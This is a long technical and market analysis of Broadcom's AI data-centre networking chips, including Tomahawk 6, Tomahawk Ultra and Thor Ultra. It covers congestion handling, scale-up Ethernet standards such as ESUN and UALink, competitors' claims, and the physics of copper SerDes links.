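A switch that measures only its own uplinks can still choose a congested path. In a two-tier network, each top switch has one link down to the destination's bottom switch, so choosing an uplink also determines the link down. Uplink 5 may be empty while the link down from top switch 5 is full of traffic from other racks.

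To avoid this, Broadcom added global load balancing, which accounts for congestion further along the path. Tomahawk 5 already had it, and ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched for 1.6TbE Generation* lists a second version for Tomahawk 6. It is one of the functions that Broadcom (2025) calls Cognitive Routing 2.0, which also include faster detection of failed links.

### Congestion signals

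Better paths can't help when too many senders want to reach the same receiver. If ten accelerators each send 800 gigabits per second to one with an 800-gigabit card, perhaps because it holds a popular expert, the last link gets ten times as much data as it can carry. This is called incast, and the senders have to slow down. Vaidya describes several signals that let them know:

- Explicit congestion notification (ECN) is a mark that the switch puts on packets when a queue gets too long. The receiver reports the marks to the sender. They show that there is congestion on the path but not how much capacity is left.
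- Congestion signaling (CSIG) adds information about the path to the packets as they travel. The receiver sends it back, so the sender learns where the bottleneck is and how much capacity is available.
- Packet trimming replaces dropping a whole packet. The switch removes the contents and sends the header on with high priority, so the receiver quickly finds out which packet is missing and can request it again.
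- A back-to-sender notification goes directly from the switch to the sender, without passing through the receiver first.

Fast feedback matters because an 800-gigabit card can send 1.5 megabytes in 15 microseconds, the longest round-trip time Broadcom gives for scale-out networks. On such a path, the card finishes sending any smaller transfer before the receiver's first report arrives. A back-to-sender notification travels a shorter path.

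Some of these signals are more established than others. Broadcom lists packet trimming among Tomahawk 6's features. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that develops open Ethernet standards for AI and scientific computing, includes CSIG in version 1.1 of its specification. At a networking conference in 2026, Google described its experience of using CSIG.

Traditionally, switches choose the paths and network cards set the sending speed, with little coordination between them. A receiver may detect congestion but not whether it comes from a bad path, which requires a different route, or from incast (many senders transmitting to one receiver at once), which requires a lower speed. Newer designs give both jobs to the sending card, which can use all the feedback to choose between rerouting and slowing down.

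Tomahawk 6 supports this approach, which Del Vecchio calls an endpoint-scheduled fabric. Broadcom's Jericho family instead schedules traffic in the switches and works with simpler cards. Broadcom told Gazettabyte that customers want both.

### How Thor Ultra handles a transfer

Spraying requires a different kind of network card. Traditional remote direct memory access sends each transfer along one path and requires the packets to arrive in order. If packet 10 is missing when packet 11 arrives, the receiver discards packet 11 and everything after it, and the sender starts again from packet 10. With 4-kilobyte packets, an 800-gigabit card sends about 370 in a 15-microsecond round trip, so one lost packet can force it to resend hundreds. If a switch sprayed packets to such a card, many would arrive out of order, and the card would treat the late ones as lost.

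Thor Ultra avoids this, as Shah's slides explain. A large write from one accelerator's memory to another's goes as follows:

1. The sending card splits the data into packets and chooses a path for each one. It does this by varying a value in the header that affects which uplink the switches pick. It can also spread the packets over up to eight ports, each connected to a separate network plane.
2. Each packet includes the information needed to put its contents in the right place. The receiving card writes them to memory as soon as they arrive, in any order, and keeps track of the packets in a bitmap, which has one bit for each.
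3. The receiving card sends back a report based on the bitmap. If only packet 10 is missing, the sender resends only packet 10. It also has a timer for each packet in case no report arrives.
4. Once all the packets are there, the card notifies the software that the transfer is complete.

Thor Ultra still processes ordinary "sends" and atomic operations, such as changing a shared counter, in sequence. A send goes into the next available buffer, and the result of an atomic operation can depend on what came before. The parts of a write can arrive in any order because the write has a fixed destination in memory.

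To handle incast, the receiving card limits how much the senders can transmit. It divides credits, which are permissions to send a certain amount of data, among the active senders. Ten senders sharing an 800-gigabit card equally would get 80 gigabits per second each. Waiting for the first credits would waste a round trip, so a new sender can start at full speed with speculative credits. The receiver then adjusts the allocation using ECN, CSIG and trimmed packets.

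### Thor Ultra and the Ultra Ethernet transport

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium has its own protocol for such transfers, the Ultra Ethernet Transport (UET). When Broadcom introduced Thor Ultra in October 2025, it described the card as "fully feature compliant" with the consortium's specification. The consortium's *UEC Steering Member Broadcom's Thor Ultra 800G NIC* also calls the card fully compliant and lists multiple paths, out-of-order delivery and selective retransmission among its features.

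In the engineers' slides from August 2026, Shah calls Thor Ultra's protocol enhanced RoCE, an extension of the older standard for remote direct memory access over Ethernet. He describes it as an extended version of MRC, the protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their multi-plane clusters. Vaidya lists UET, MRC and enhanced RoCE as separate protocols and mentions only the last two for Thor Ultra. The card clearly has the main features that Ultra Ethernet calls for, but its compliance doesn't mean that customers are running UET on it.

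### Tests and sales prospects for the card

Shah's slides also report tests over an 800-gigabit connection between two systems, in which the card reached 781 gigabits per second for large writes and about 88% of full speed for 32-kilobyte messages.

Another test used two servers with eight GPUs each and sixteen 400-gigabit connections to a switch. All-reduce reached 384 of a possible 400 gigabytes per second, all-gather 382 and reduce-scatter 380. The slides list all three as above 96% of the maximum, but these speeds are 95% to 96% of it. All-to-all reached 85 of a possible 93 gigabytes per second.

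The tests show that the card can run at close to its rated speed, which is a good result. But two servers can't create the congestion of a large cluster, so the tests don't show how well the card handles spraying over hundreds of paths, incast or packet loss. Handling these well is the reason to buy it. The tests also don't include a competitor's card.

A large cluster would need far more Thor Ultra cards than switch chips. By Del Vecchio's rule, connecting 131,072 accelerators at 800 gigabits per second each takes 3,072 Tomahawk 6 chips in two tiers. With one card per accelerator, that is about 43 cards for every switch chip. Each card draws at most 50 to 55 watts without its optical modules, so the cards together would draw at most 6.6 to 7.2 megawatts. The switch chips together would draw less than 3.1 megawatts.

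Broadcom can't count on selling all those cards, though. ServeTheHome wrote at the Tomahawk 6 launch that Nvidia was effectively closing its accelerator systems to other companies' network cards. This is less of a risk for Tomahawk 6, which works with any Ethernet card. Thor Ultra is also newer than Tomahawk 6. Telecompetitor's *Broadcom Introduces 800G NIC and New Ethernet Switch* reported that samples were available when Broadcom announced the card, and Shah still called the GPU results "initial data" in August 2026.

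### From first samples to wide use

Broadcom announced the first Tomahawk 6 shipments on 3 June 2025. These were samples, which customers use to design and test their own equipment. Del Vecchio told Gazettabyte that production would follow within seven months. Tomahawk 6 Davisson, a version with co-packaged optics, began shipping in October 2025, according to Broadcom (2025).

On 12 March 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced that Tomahawk 6 was shipping in production volume and said the chip had gone from samples to production in less than three quarters. The announcement came slightly more than nine months after the launch, so production probably started a little before the announcement. That is later than Del Vecchio predicted, but still quick for the first multi-die design in the Tomahawk family.

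Equipment makers need time to build switches around the chip. Del Vecchio had expected their products in the first quarter of 2026 and deployments in the second. ServerNews' *СЖО и 1,6 Тбит/с на порт* (2026) reported that Arista, a large switch maker, announced its 7060XE7 family in June. DriveNets planned to release its systems in the third quarter, according to Telecompaper's *DriveNets prepares Q3 release of Tomahawk 6-powered rack systems*. Hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, don't have to wait for these products if they have switches built to their own designs.

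Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, told analysts on 2 September that "pretty much all" of the hyperscalers building custom accelerators with Broadcom had deployed both versions of Tomahawk 6 (transcript from StatementDog). He said companies that didn't use Broadcom's accelerators were also using the chip. Customers first used it in scale-out networks, and some now also use it inside racks.

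Kawwas didn't give a number of chips, and a company can count as a user after one modest deployment, so his statement is better evidence of how many large customers have accepted the chip than of how much they have bought. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reported that Harlan Sur, a J.P. Morgan analyst on the call, said he had heard that Tomahawk 6 was almost sold out for the following year. Kawwas called the chip "a phenomenal success" but didn't confirm this.

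### Tomahawk 7

Tomahawk 7 will double the capacity again, to about 200 Tb/s. In June 2026, Tan said Broadcom would tape out the chip, or send the finished design to the factory, that quarter. On 2 September he said it had just done so.

Tomahawk 7's lane speed is less certain. Sur described the chip as having 200-gigabit SerDes. Kawwas didn't correct him, but his answer was about Tomahawk 6, and neither he nor Tan gave a lane speed for Tomahawk 7. If the chip has exactly twice Tomahawk 6's capacity, it would have 1,024 lanes at 200 gigabits or 512 at 400. The 200-gigabit version seems plausible because Broadcom already makes a package with 1,024 lanes at 100 gigabits. But Tan mentioned 400-gigabit SerDes in June, when he was discussing copper links inside racks.

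The choice between 1,024 and 512 lanes affects the size of the networks that customers can build. If every lane could serve as a port, a two-tier network could connect 524,288 endpoints at 200 gigabits per second each with 1,024 lanes, or 131,072 endpoints at 400 gigabits per second each with 512.

Tan didn't give a shipping date either. The Next Platform wrote in June 2025 that Tomahawk 7 was two years away, which would mean mid-2027. Such a chip usually takes several months to go from tape-out to samples, so samples in the first half of 2027 look realistic. If volume production then takes as long as it did for Tomahawk 6, it would start between late 2027 and early 2028. Tomahawk 7 is therefore unlikely to contribute much to Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2027, which ends around the start of November 2027.

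### Was Tomahawk 6 the only 100-terabit switch?

Tan told analysts in June 2026 that Broadcom had been shipping "the industry's only 100 terabit Ethernet switch" for over a year (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He was counting from the first samples; Broadcom had announced volume production only three months earlier.

Other companies had also announced 102.4 Tb/s switches. Bob Wheeler, an analyst at the market research firm LightCounting, told Gazettabyte when Tomahawk 6 launched that Nvidia had already announced one for production in 2026. Cisco announced its own chip, the Silicon One G300, on 10 February 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco's Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). Marvell was about to start sampling the T100 in July.

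| | Announced | Progress | Main way of selling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | June 2025 | Samples in June 2025, volume production by March 2026 | Chips for other companies' switches |
| Nvidia's Spectrum switch | Before June 2025 | Production planned for 2026 | Finished switches |
| Cisco Silicon One G300 | February 2026 | Planned for new Cisco switches | Cisco's own switches |
| Marvell Teralynx T100 | By July 2026 | Samples due in July 2026 | Chips |

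Tan's claim was about shipping, so the announcements alone don't disprove it. Broadcom was clearly ahead of Marvell, whose samples came more than a year later. Whether Broadcom was still the only supplier in June 2026 depends mainly on whether Nvidia had begun deliveries by then, which a production date of "2026" doesn't establish. The claim is more likely to be true if it covers only chips sold to other switch makers, because Nvidia sells complete switches and Cisco uses its chips mainly in its own equipment.

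In September, Tan said instead that Broadcom had been "first to market" with a 100-terabit switch. He didn't explain the change, but the dates support this claim much better.

He also said in June that Broadcom was at least one generation ahead in networking. Broadcom's last two generations came 34 months apart, while Marvell's samples were about 13 months behind Tomahawk 6. That gap is slightly longer than the six months to a year that Broadcom claimed at launch. Broadcom can say it is already working on the next generation while competitors bring out this one, but that design is still at the factory and customers can't buy it yet.

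### Performance comparisons

The G300 and Tomahawk 6 have very similar basic specifications. Both use a 3-nanometre process and offer 512 lanes at 200 Gb/s, or 64 ports at 1.6 Tb/s. Only Tomahawk 6 is also available with 1,024 slower lanes.

Cisco promotes the G300's handling of congestion. The chip's ports share one packet buffer, so a burst of traffic at one port can use memory that the others don't need. The G300s in a network also exchange information to build a map of congestion, which has the same purpose as Broadcom's global load balancing. Customers can reprogram the chip to add network functions after installing it.

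Cisco says these features increase network utilisation by 33% and shorten jobs by 28%, compared with a simulated network that didn't optimise its choice of paths. IEEE ComSoc repeats the 33% figure when comparing the G300 with Tomahawk 6, but Cisco's baseline wasn't Broadcom's chip, which also has adaptive routing. The result therefore suggests that good load balancing helps, but not that Cisco's is better than Broadcom's.

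The 28% reduction also can't apply to every job, because a better network can shorten only the time that accelerators spend waiting for data. A job has to spend more than 28% of its time waiting to get that reduction. The least affected model in Li and colleagues' training records never spent that much of its time on communication.

Marvell's 25% power saving is also the manufacturer's own figure, and Morgan doesn't specify which chip or design Marvell used for comparison. None of these figures comes from running the same workload on two companies' 102.4 Tb/s switches. So Broadcom has a well-documented lead in getting its chip to customers, but there is no comparable evidence that its chip is faster or more efficient than its competitors'.

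## Tomahawk Ultra and the use of Ethernet inside the rack

Accelerators exchange messages between racks, but inside a rack they can also read and write each other's memory directly, often in pieces of a few hundred bytes or less. Ordinary Ethernet handled this badly, so Broadcom designed a separate switch chip, Tomahawk Ultra, which it announced in July 2025. The main alternative is NVLink, the connection in Nvidia's own racks. Another, the open standard UALink, lost one of its switch makers in December 2026.

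### What accelerators need from a scale-up network

When an accelerator sends a message to another rack, its software prepares the data, passes it to the network card and can then do other work. Inside a scale-up group, a calculation can read a number from another accelerator's memory with much the same instruction it would use for local memory, but it may have to wait for the number to arrive. So Vaidya rates scale-up networks as more sensitive than scale-out networks to delay and to variations in delay.

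Because the requests are small, headers take up a larger share of each packet. A header that is negligible on a 4-kilobyte packet can be larger than the data in a 32-byte write. Lost packets also do more harm, because an accelerator's memory system relies on every read returning an answer. Arista's *The sun rises on scale up Ethernet* lists reliable, in-order delivery among the features normally expected of a scale-up network. Traffic usually crosses only one switch, though, so designers can leave out most of the routing machinery and use a simpler protocol.

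The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's improvements don't meet all of these needs. According to SemiAnalysis' *The new AI networks*, the consortium mainly aimed at scale-out networks, with round trips of 1 to 20 microseconds. Xu and colleagues estimate that serving Llama 3.1 405B leaves only 4 to 10 microseconds for a complete exchange, which can take many trips.

### Link-layer retry and credits

A packet can get lost because electrical noise corrupts it on the cable or because it arrives at a full buffer.

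Link-layer retry (LLR) deals with the noise. The sending end of each link numbers its packets and keeps copies until the receiving end confirms them. In Vaidya's example, packet 1 arrives but packet 2 doesn't, so the receiving end requests packet 2 and the sending end resends packets 2 and 3.

Traditional remote direct memory access resends data in the same way, but link-layer retry has much less to resend because it works over a single cable rather than across a whole data centre. If the request takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a sender running at 800 gigabits per second, the sender has to resend about 20 kilobytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for a 15-microsecond round trip.

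Credit-based flow control (CBFC) prevents the overflows. With ordinary Ethernet, a device keeps sending until it gets a pause signal, so the receiver has to send the signal early and reserve room for packets already on the way. With CBFC, the receiver reports its buffer space to the sender as credits. The sender uses up credits as it transmits and stops when it runs out. The two ends can keep separate credits for different classes of traffic. They also negotiate automatically whether to use CBFC, so the switch can still connect to ordinary Ethernet equipment.

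Unlike Thor Ultra's credits, which come from the final receiver, these apply separately to each link.

Neither feature adds capacity. If several accelerators send to the same one at full speed, their packets now wait instead of being dropped, and this can delay other traffic, as also happens with pause signals.

### Shorter headers

An ordinary Ethernet header has 48-bit addresses for the sender and the destination. An Internet Protocol (IP) header adds another pair so that packets can travel between networks. A scale-up group needs much less address information, since 10 bits are enough to number 1,024 accelerators.

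Broadcom (2025) says Tomahawk Ultra can shorten the headers from 46 bytes to as few as 10. The industry's common format for scale-up Ethernet also leaves out the IP header, as the test-equipment maker Keysight explains in *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026). RoCEv2, the usual protocol for remote direct memory access in scale-out networks, includes that header.

The table shows how much of each packet is data, counting only the headers as overhead.

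| Data in the packet | With 46 bytes of headers | With 10 bytes of headers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 41% | 76% |
| 64 bytes | 58% | 86% |
| 256 bytes | 85% | 96% |
| 4,096 bytes | 98.9% | 99.8% |

The gain from shorter headers is less than one percentage point for the large packets common in scale-out networks, but for small memory writes they can nearly double the amount of data a link carries. Vaidya says that packets with short headers can share a link with packets that have ordinary ones, and that operators can keep their usual management tools.

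### Lighter error correction

High-speed Ethernet links use forward error correction, which adds check symbols to the data so that the receiver can repair small errors. This causes some delay because the receiver has to collect a whole block before it can finish checking it.

The standard error-correcting code uses blocks of 544 symbols and can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in each. Tomahawk Ultra can use a lighter code, RS272, with blocks half as long. The receiver waits less for each block but can repair only seven symbols in it. That is a reasonable trade on the short cables inside a rack, especially with link-layer retry, in which the sender resends any packet the code can't repair.

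### Adding numbers inside the switch

In the earlier all-reduce example, accelerators A, B, C and D passed partial sums around a ring, and each sent six chunks in six steps. Tomahawk Ultra can do the addition itself. Each accelerator sends its four chunks to the switch, which adds the corresponding chunks and returns the sums 1111, 2222, 3333 and 4444 to every accelerator.

Each accelerator now sends its list once instead of one and a half times. In a large group the saving approaches half.

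For short messages, the reduction in steps matters more. Broadcom gives a delay of less than 400 nanoseconds for a trip from one accelerator to another through the switch. A ring of eight accelerators takes 14 steps, so the delays alone could add up to 5.6 microseconds, which uses most or all of Xu and colleagues' allowance. A ring of 64 takes 126 steps, or about 50 microseconds. If the switch does the addition, the data makes roughly one trip however large the group is, plus the time to transmit and add the numbers. (Engineers wouldn't use a ring for short messages in a group of 64, so the real gain is smaller than this comparison suggests.)

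Broadcom lists all-reduce, all-gather and broadcast among the operations the chip can perform, and says they work with any company's accelerators. It says the feature "can reduce job completion time" but doesn't give a measured speed-up. Nvidia's NVLink switches can also add numbers, so the feature helps Ethernet catch up with NVLink rather than overtake it.

### Tomahawk Ultra's speed and how Broadcom measured it

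Tomahawk Ultra carries 51.2 Tb/s, or 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, which is the same capacity as Tomahawk 5 and half that of Tomahawk 6. It also has the same pin layout as Tomahawk 5, so equipment makers can reuse much of their existing circuit-board design.

Broadcom gives the delay through the switch as 250 nanoseconds at full throughput. Vaidya's slides from August 2026 plot the minimum and maximum port-to-port delay that Broadcom measured for each port, at 800 gigabits per second with the lighter error correction. Every port stayed below 250 nanoseconds, so the figure doesn't hold only for the fastest port.

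The slides don't give the packet size or the traffic pattern, though. A switch can run at full throughput without queues if every input sends to a different output, but the delay can be much longer than 250 nanoseconds when several inputs send to the same output.

The 400-nanosecond figure includes 250 nanoseconds for the switch, which leaves about 150 for the cables and the circuits in both accelerators. A memory read needs a request and a reply, so it could take up to 800 nanoseconds plus the memory's own access time.

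Broadcom also says the chip can forward up to 77 billion packets per second at the minimum size of 64 bytes. That is close to the theoretical limit at 51.2 Tb/s, which is about 76 billion because Ethernet puts the equivalent of 20 bytes between packets for spacing and synchronisation. Tomahawk Ultra can therefore forward the smallest packets as fast as they arrive, which large switch chips often can't do.

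A 64-byte packet with 46 bytes of headers can carry at most 18 bytes of data, so the switch would deliver about 11 Tb/s of useful data. Cutting the headers to 10 bytes would raise that to about 33 Tb/s. A high packet rate is therefore much more useful with short headers.

Tomahawk Ultra's power consumption is less clear. In Broadcom's release, the equipment maker Inventec praises the switch's efficiency, citing "800W at 51.2T performance", which may be the figure for the chip alone or for the whole switch. If it is for the chip alone, Tomahawk Ultra uses considerably more power than Tomahawk 5, which Del Vecchio put at less than 512 watts.

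### Scale-Up Ethernet, Broadcom's design for the accelerator's side

Ethernet inside the rack requires a fast switch and circuits in the accelerator that turn memory requests into packets. Broadcom's specification for these circuits is Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE). APNIC's *Scale up fabrics* reported in June 2025 that Broadcom had released the specification and wanted to standardise it through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group in which data centre operators and suppliers share hardware designs. Synopsys' *Ethernet Standards for Scale-Up AI* dates version 1.0 to 5 September 2025.

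A small write from accelerator A to accelerator B goes roughly like this:

1. A calculation on A writes a number to an address in B's memory.
2. A's network circuit can pack this write together with others for B, so that they share one set of headers.
3. It adds the short header, which identifies B.
4. The link layer numbers the packet, checks that the switch has room for it and sends it.
5. The switch reads the header and forwards the packet over B's link, which has its own numbering and credits.
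6. B's network circuit unpacks the writes and puts the data into memory.

The network circuits take up space and power on the accelerator that could otherwise go to computation. Broadcom therefore also offers SUE-Lite, a smaller version that keeps the low latency and the protection against packet loss.

### ESUN, the shared standard

Few accelerator makers would want to depend on a specification that one switch supplier controls. In October 2025, OCP launched Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), an industry effort that Meta announced in *OCP Summit 2025* (2025). Arista names the twelve founders: AMD, Arista, Arm, Broadcom, Cisco, HPE, Marvell, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia's membership is notable because most of the others want an alternative to its NVLink.

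OCP published version 1.0 of the ESUN specification in February 2026. By then more than 175 companies were taking part, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics*. The document is titled a base specification of "Network Operator Requirements", which suggests that it mainly sets out what operators want from the equipment. Joining requires little of a company, so the number of members shows interest more than commitment to buy.

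ESUN standardises how switches handle packets but leaves much of the accelerator's side open, including the transport, which packs memory requests, keeps them in order and handles failures. Vaidya's slides show that designers can use SUE's transport, one from the Ultra Ethernet Consortium or their own, and he says they are already making different choices.

This limits what customers gain from an open standard. A company should be able to replace one maker's ESUN switch with another's, but it can't necessarily put two makers' accelerators in the same scale-up group, since they may use different transports. Vaidya's diagram is based on a group with only one kind of accelerator.

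By late 2026, ESUN had appeared in product designs but wasn't yet widely used. In October, Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) wrote in *OCP Summit 2026* that Meta, one of the founders, was still "moving toward an ESUN-based implementation with future chips". The same month, Arista introduced designs for complete racks that use ESUN for scale-up. In *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*, Cooney (2026) lists AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm as partners.

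### NVLink and the advantage of a complete system

The best argument for NVLink is that it already works as a complete system. Nvidia designs the GPU, the links, the switches and the software together, and sells them as a rack of 72 GPUs. The customer doesn't have to combine parts from different suppliers or find out whose part is causing a fault. NVLink also gives each GPU several times the bandwidth of its connection to other racks. In a scale-up network, where one bad link can stop the whole group, it's reasonable to pay extra for a combination that many others already use.

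Arista's racks partly address this. Besides switches, they include liquid-cooling pipes, leak detection, power shelves and backup batteries, so a customer with its own accelerators has less to assemble. But they are newer than Nvidia's racks, and several companies have to make their products work together.

Ethernet's supporters put more weight on choice. Broadcom's Kawwas told analysts in September that Ethernet is "open, anybody can connect to it" (StatementDog's transcript). At ESUN's launch, Ram Velaga, who runs Broadcom's switch business, had already called Ethernet the only open, economical and scalable technology for all three kinds of AI network (Converge Digest, *OCP Summit keynote Broadcom's Ram Velaga outlines ESUN*). A company that uses Ethernet everywhere can buy from more suppliers and train its engineers on one set of tools.

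Nvidia has responded with NVLink Fusion, a programme that since 2025 has let other companies connect their own processors to NVLink. But those companies would still depend on a competitor for a central part of their systems.

Ethernet switches also have more bandwidth. Vaidya puts the largest proprietary scale-up switch at 28.8 Tb/s, compared with 102.4 Tb/s for Tomahawk 6. Each Tomahawk 6 chip can connect to 512 accelerators through 200-gigabit ports, so 32 chips can connect all 512 in a single tier at 6.4 Tb/s each. Larger groups especially help mixture-of-experts models because more of the experts fit inside the fast network, but a group of 512 may need optical links instead of copper cables.

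Some comparisons exaggerate the difference. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom launches Tomahawk Ultra to speed up AI data crunching* repeats a Reuters report that the chip can connect up to four times as many processors as Nvidia's competing switch. Tomahawk Ultra has 1.8 times the capacity of Nvidia's 28.8 Tb/s switch, so if it connected four times as many processors, each would get less than half as much bandwidth. The customer would have to buy more switches to make up for that.

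Tan told analysts that Tomahawk Ultra performs "just as well as anything else" on delay and packet loss. That may be true, but Broadcom's published measurements don't include an NVLink switch. Ethernet may not need to outperform NVLink, because customers who buy Nvidia's racks get NVLink with them, and companies that design their own accelerators mostly need a network that is fast enough and doesn't come from Nvidia.

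### UALink moves onto Ethernet

UALink once looked like the obvious choice for such companies. It is an open standard, like Ethernet, but its designers built it specifically for memory reads and writes between accelerators, so they didn't have to work around a packet format meant for office networks and the internet. The UALink Consortium published version 1.0 in 2025.

Native UALink's weakness is that it needs its own switch chips, which are useful only for scale-up and only to customers whose accelerators support it. A maker of Ethernet switch chips can spread development costs over scale-up, scale-out and ordinary data centre networks. Ethernet has also gained link-layer retry, credit-based flow control and short headers, which weakened the technical case for a separate network.

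Marvell has cancelled its native UALink switches and will concentrate on UALink over Ethernet, ESUN and other Ethernet products for scale-up, according to *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026). Its chief executive told analysts that "as they say in the networking business, Ethernet always wins". Marvell already sells Ethernet chips, so the change fits its business, but it also meant giving up a product the company had chosen to develop.

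UALink over Ethernet handles memory requests as UALink does but sends them in Ethernet packets. Vaidya already lists it among the transports for scale-up Ethernet. UALink could therefore remain in use in accelerators even if native UALink switches disappear.

This is good news for Ethernet, but only partly for Broadcom. Customers who had planned to use UALink switches may now buy Tomahawk chips, but Marvell will compete for the same orders. Large customers also like to have more than one supplier. Meta, for example, has designed one version of its new 102.4 Tb/s scale-out switch with a Broadcom chip and another with an Nvidia chip, as Sunkad and Baldonado describe. With a common standard like ESUN, customers could do the same inside the rack.

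Other connections are also competing for this market. Astera Labs, which makes connectivity chips for data centres, expects its Scorpio switch chips to become its largest source of revenue by the end of 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver*). The company attributes this to demand for scale-up networks.

### Who uses Ethernet for scale-up

Several accelerators already use Ethernet for scale-up or have designs that would.

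| System | Scale-up connection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVLink, 72 GPUs | Nvidia's own rack |
| Meta MTIA 300 | Ethernet through a 51.2 Tb/s switch | Meta's current system |
| Meta's next MTIA rack | Ethernet through 102.4 Tb/s chips, 72 accelerators | Previewed in October 2026 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 with Tomahawk Ultra | Ethernet, up to 64 accelerators per rack | Intel described it at the chip's launch |
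| Arista's partner racks | Ethernet with ESUN | Designs introduced in October 2026 |
| Google's TPUs in a torus | Direct links between accelerators | No packet switches for scale-up |

Meta's system is the best-documented example. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes Meta's chip as an accelerator for training the models that rank and recommend content, with network cards built into the package as chiplets. Each accelerator has 6.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth through a switch that Meta calls Tahan. The switch has the same capacity as Tomahawk 5 and Tomahawk Ultra, but that doesn't establish who made its chip.

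On 2 September 2026, Kawwas told analysts that customers were starting to deploy Tomahawk Ultra that quarter, and that he expected more deployments in fiscal 2027. He said the level of adoption had surprised Broadcom. Deployment began about 14 months after Broadcom announced in July 2025 that the chip was "shipping now for deployment". The early shipments were probably for testing and equipment design. Accelerators also take years to develop, and designers could hardly have added the circuits for SUE to one that was nearly finished in mid-2025.

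On the same call, Tan said Tomahawk Ultra made scale-up possible over Ethernet "for the first time". But Kawwas said customers who build accelerators with Broadcom had already used Tomahawk 5 for scale-up and were now moving to Tomahawk 6 and, in some cases, Tomahawk Ultra. He also mentioned some GPU clusters. Ethernet was therefore in use inside racks before Tomahawk Ultra, though without all of that chip's improvements.

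Tomahawk 6 has twice the capacity of Tomahawk Ultra, so customers need half as many chips for the same bandwidth. Whether Tomahawk Ultra's shorter delay outweighs that advantage depends on the workload. If Tomahawk 6 took a full microsecond longer per trip, an all-reduce in a ring of eight would take 14 microseconds longer. In training, where Xu and colleagues allow one or two milliseconds for a large exchange, that would add about 1%. In serving, it would exceed the whole allowance of 4 to 10 microseconds. Tomahawk Ultra is therefore most attractive for serving models quickly and for other work with many small exchanges.

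Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley asked about the attach rate, meaning how often customers who buy Broadcom's accelerators also buy Tomahawk Ultra. He suggested that a company choosing Broadcom for its accelerator would naturally choose its network too. Kawwas described which chips customers were using but didn't give a rate or a number of customers.

The missing number matters because the plausible range is wide. If Meta's 6.4 Tb/s counts one direction, a similar accelerator in a single-tier network needs an eighth of a Tomahawk Ultra's capacity, or a sixteenth of a Tomahawk 6's. A TPU in a torus needs neither switch for scale-up. Tan expects Anthropic, which is deploying TPUs, to become Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027. Unless Anthropic's new TPUs use switched networks, a large part of Broadcom's accelerator sales could bring no scale-up switch sales.

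## Copper links, SerDes and PCI Express switches

A TPU in a torus doesn't need a scale-up switch, but it still needs SerDes circuits to send data to its neighbours. Broadcom uses its SerDes designs in custom accelerators as well as networking chips, and in March 2026 Tan cited them as a reason to expect networking growth. He told analysts that direct attached copper cable, which carries electrical signals without converting them to light, gives a scale-up network the lowest delay, power and cost. He said customers could keep using copper for lanes running at 200 gigabits per second, and probably for the 400-gigabit lanes due in 2028.

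### How a SerDes sends 200 gigabits per second over one lane

The simplest way to send bits over a wire is to use one voltage for 0 and another for 1. At 200 gigabits per second, that would take 200 billion pulses per second. A modern SerDes uses four voltages instead, a method known as PAM4, so each pulse carries two bits and 100 billion pulses per second are enough. The actual bit rate is slightly higher because the link also carries check data, so engineers often call these lanes 224G. Each pulse lasts about 10 trillionths of a second and takes up roughly 2 millimetres of cable, so a one-metre cable holds about 500 pulses at once.

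The drawback is that, over the same total voltage range, the gap between neighbouring levels is a third as large, so a third as much noise can cause a misreading.

Copper also distorts the pulses by weakening high frequencies more than low ones, which rounds off each pulse and leaves a tail that overlaps the next. Suppose the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each pulse adds a fifth of its level to the next. If the transmitter sends 3 and then 1, the second pulse arrives as 1.6, and the receiver would read it as a 2.

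Equalisation corrects this. The receiver has already read the 3, so it subtracts a fifth of 3 from the next pulse and gets 1. Real equalisers correct for many neighbouring pulses, and the transmitter adjusts the signal in advance to offset some of the distortion.

Most of a copper link's power goes to this correction. In *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, Kohli and Teissier (2026) estimate that a link over a passive cable, one with no electronics of its own, uses 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. Equalising the signal takes about 4 of these, combining slow signals into a fast one takes about 0.25, and using four signal levels takes another 0.25.

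The receiver still misreads some pulses. Kohli and Teissier use one wrong bit in a million as the limit for a four-level link before error correction. At 200 gigabits per second, that is 200,000 wrong bits per second. Forward error correction fixes nearly all of them.

### What sets the reach of a copper cable

Every 20 decibels (dB) of signal loss divides the voltage by ten. Broadcom's SerDes can handle a loss of more than 45 dB at 200 gigabits per second, according to Hertz (2025), *Targeting AI Workloads, Broadcom Reveals ‘World’s First 102.4 Tbps Switch’*. A loss of 45 dB leaves about 1/180 of the voltage. If the transmitter's signal spans one volt, its fastest-changing part arrives spanning less than 6 millivolts, with the four voltage levels less than 2 millivolts apart.

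A signal loses twice as many decibels in a copper cable that is twice as long. Loss also rises with frequency, because fast-changing currents flow only near the surface of the copper and the insulation around it absorbs more energy. A four-level lane has to double its frequency to double its speed, which multiplies the loss in decibels by 1.4 to 2.

The energy an electrical link needs rises exponentially with distance, because each added unit of length divides the voltage by the same factor. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures For Future HPC* (2025) compares simulated electrical and optical links between chips at 8 gigabits per second and finds that the optical link uses less energy beyond 15.1 millimetres. Copper cables lose far less of the signal per metre than the fine wiring in that simulation, so they remain competitive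 over much longer distances.

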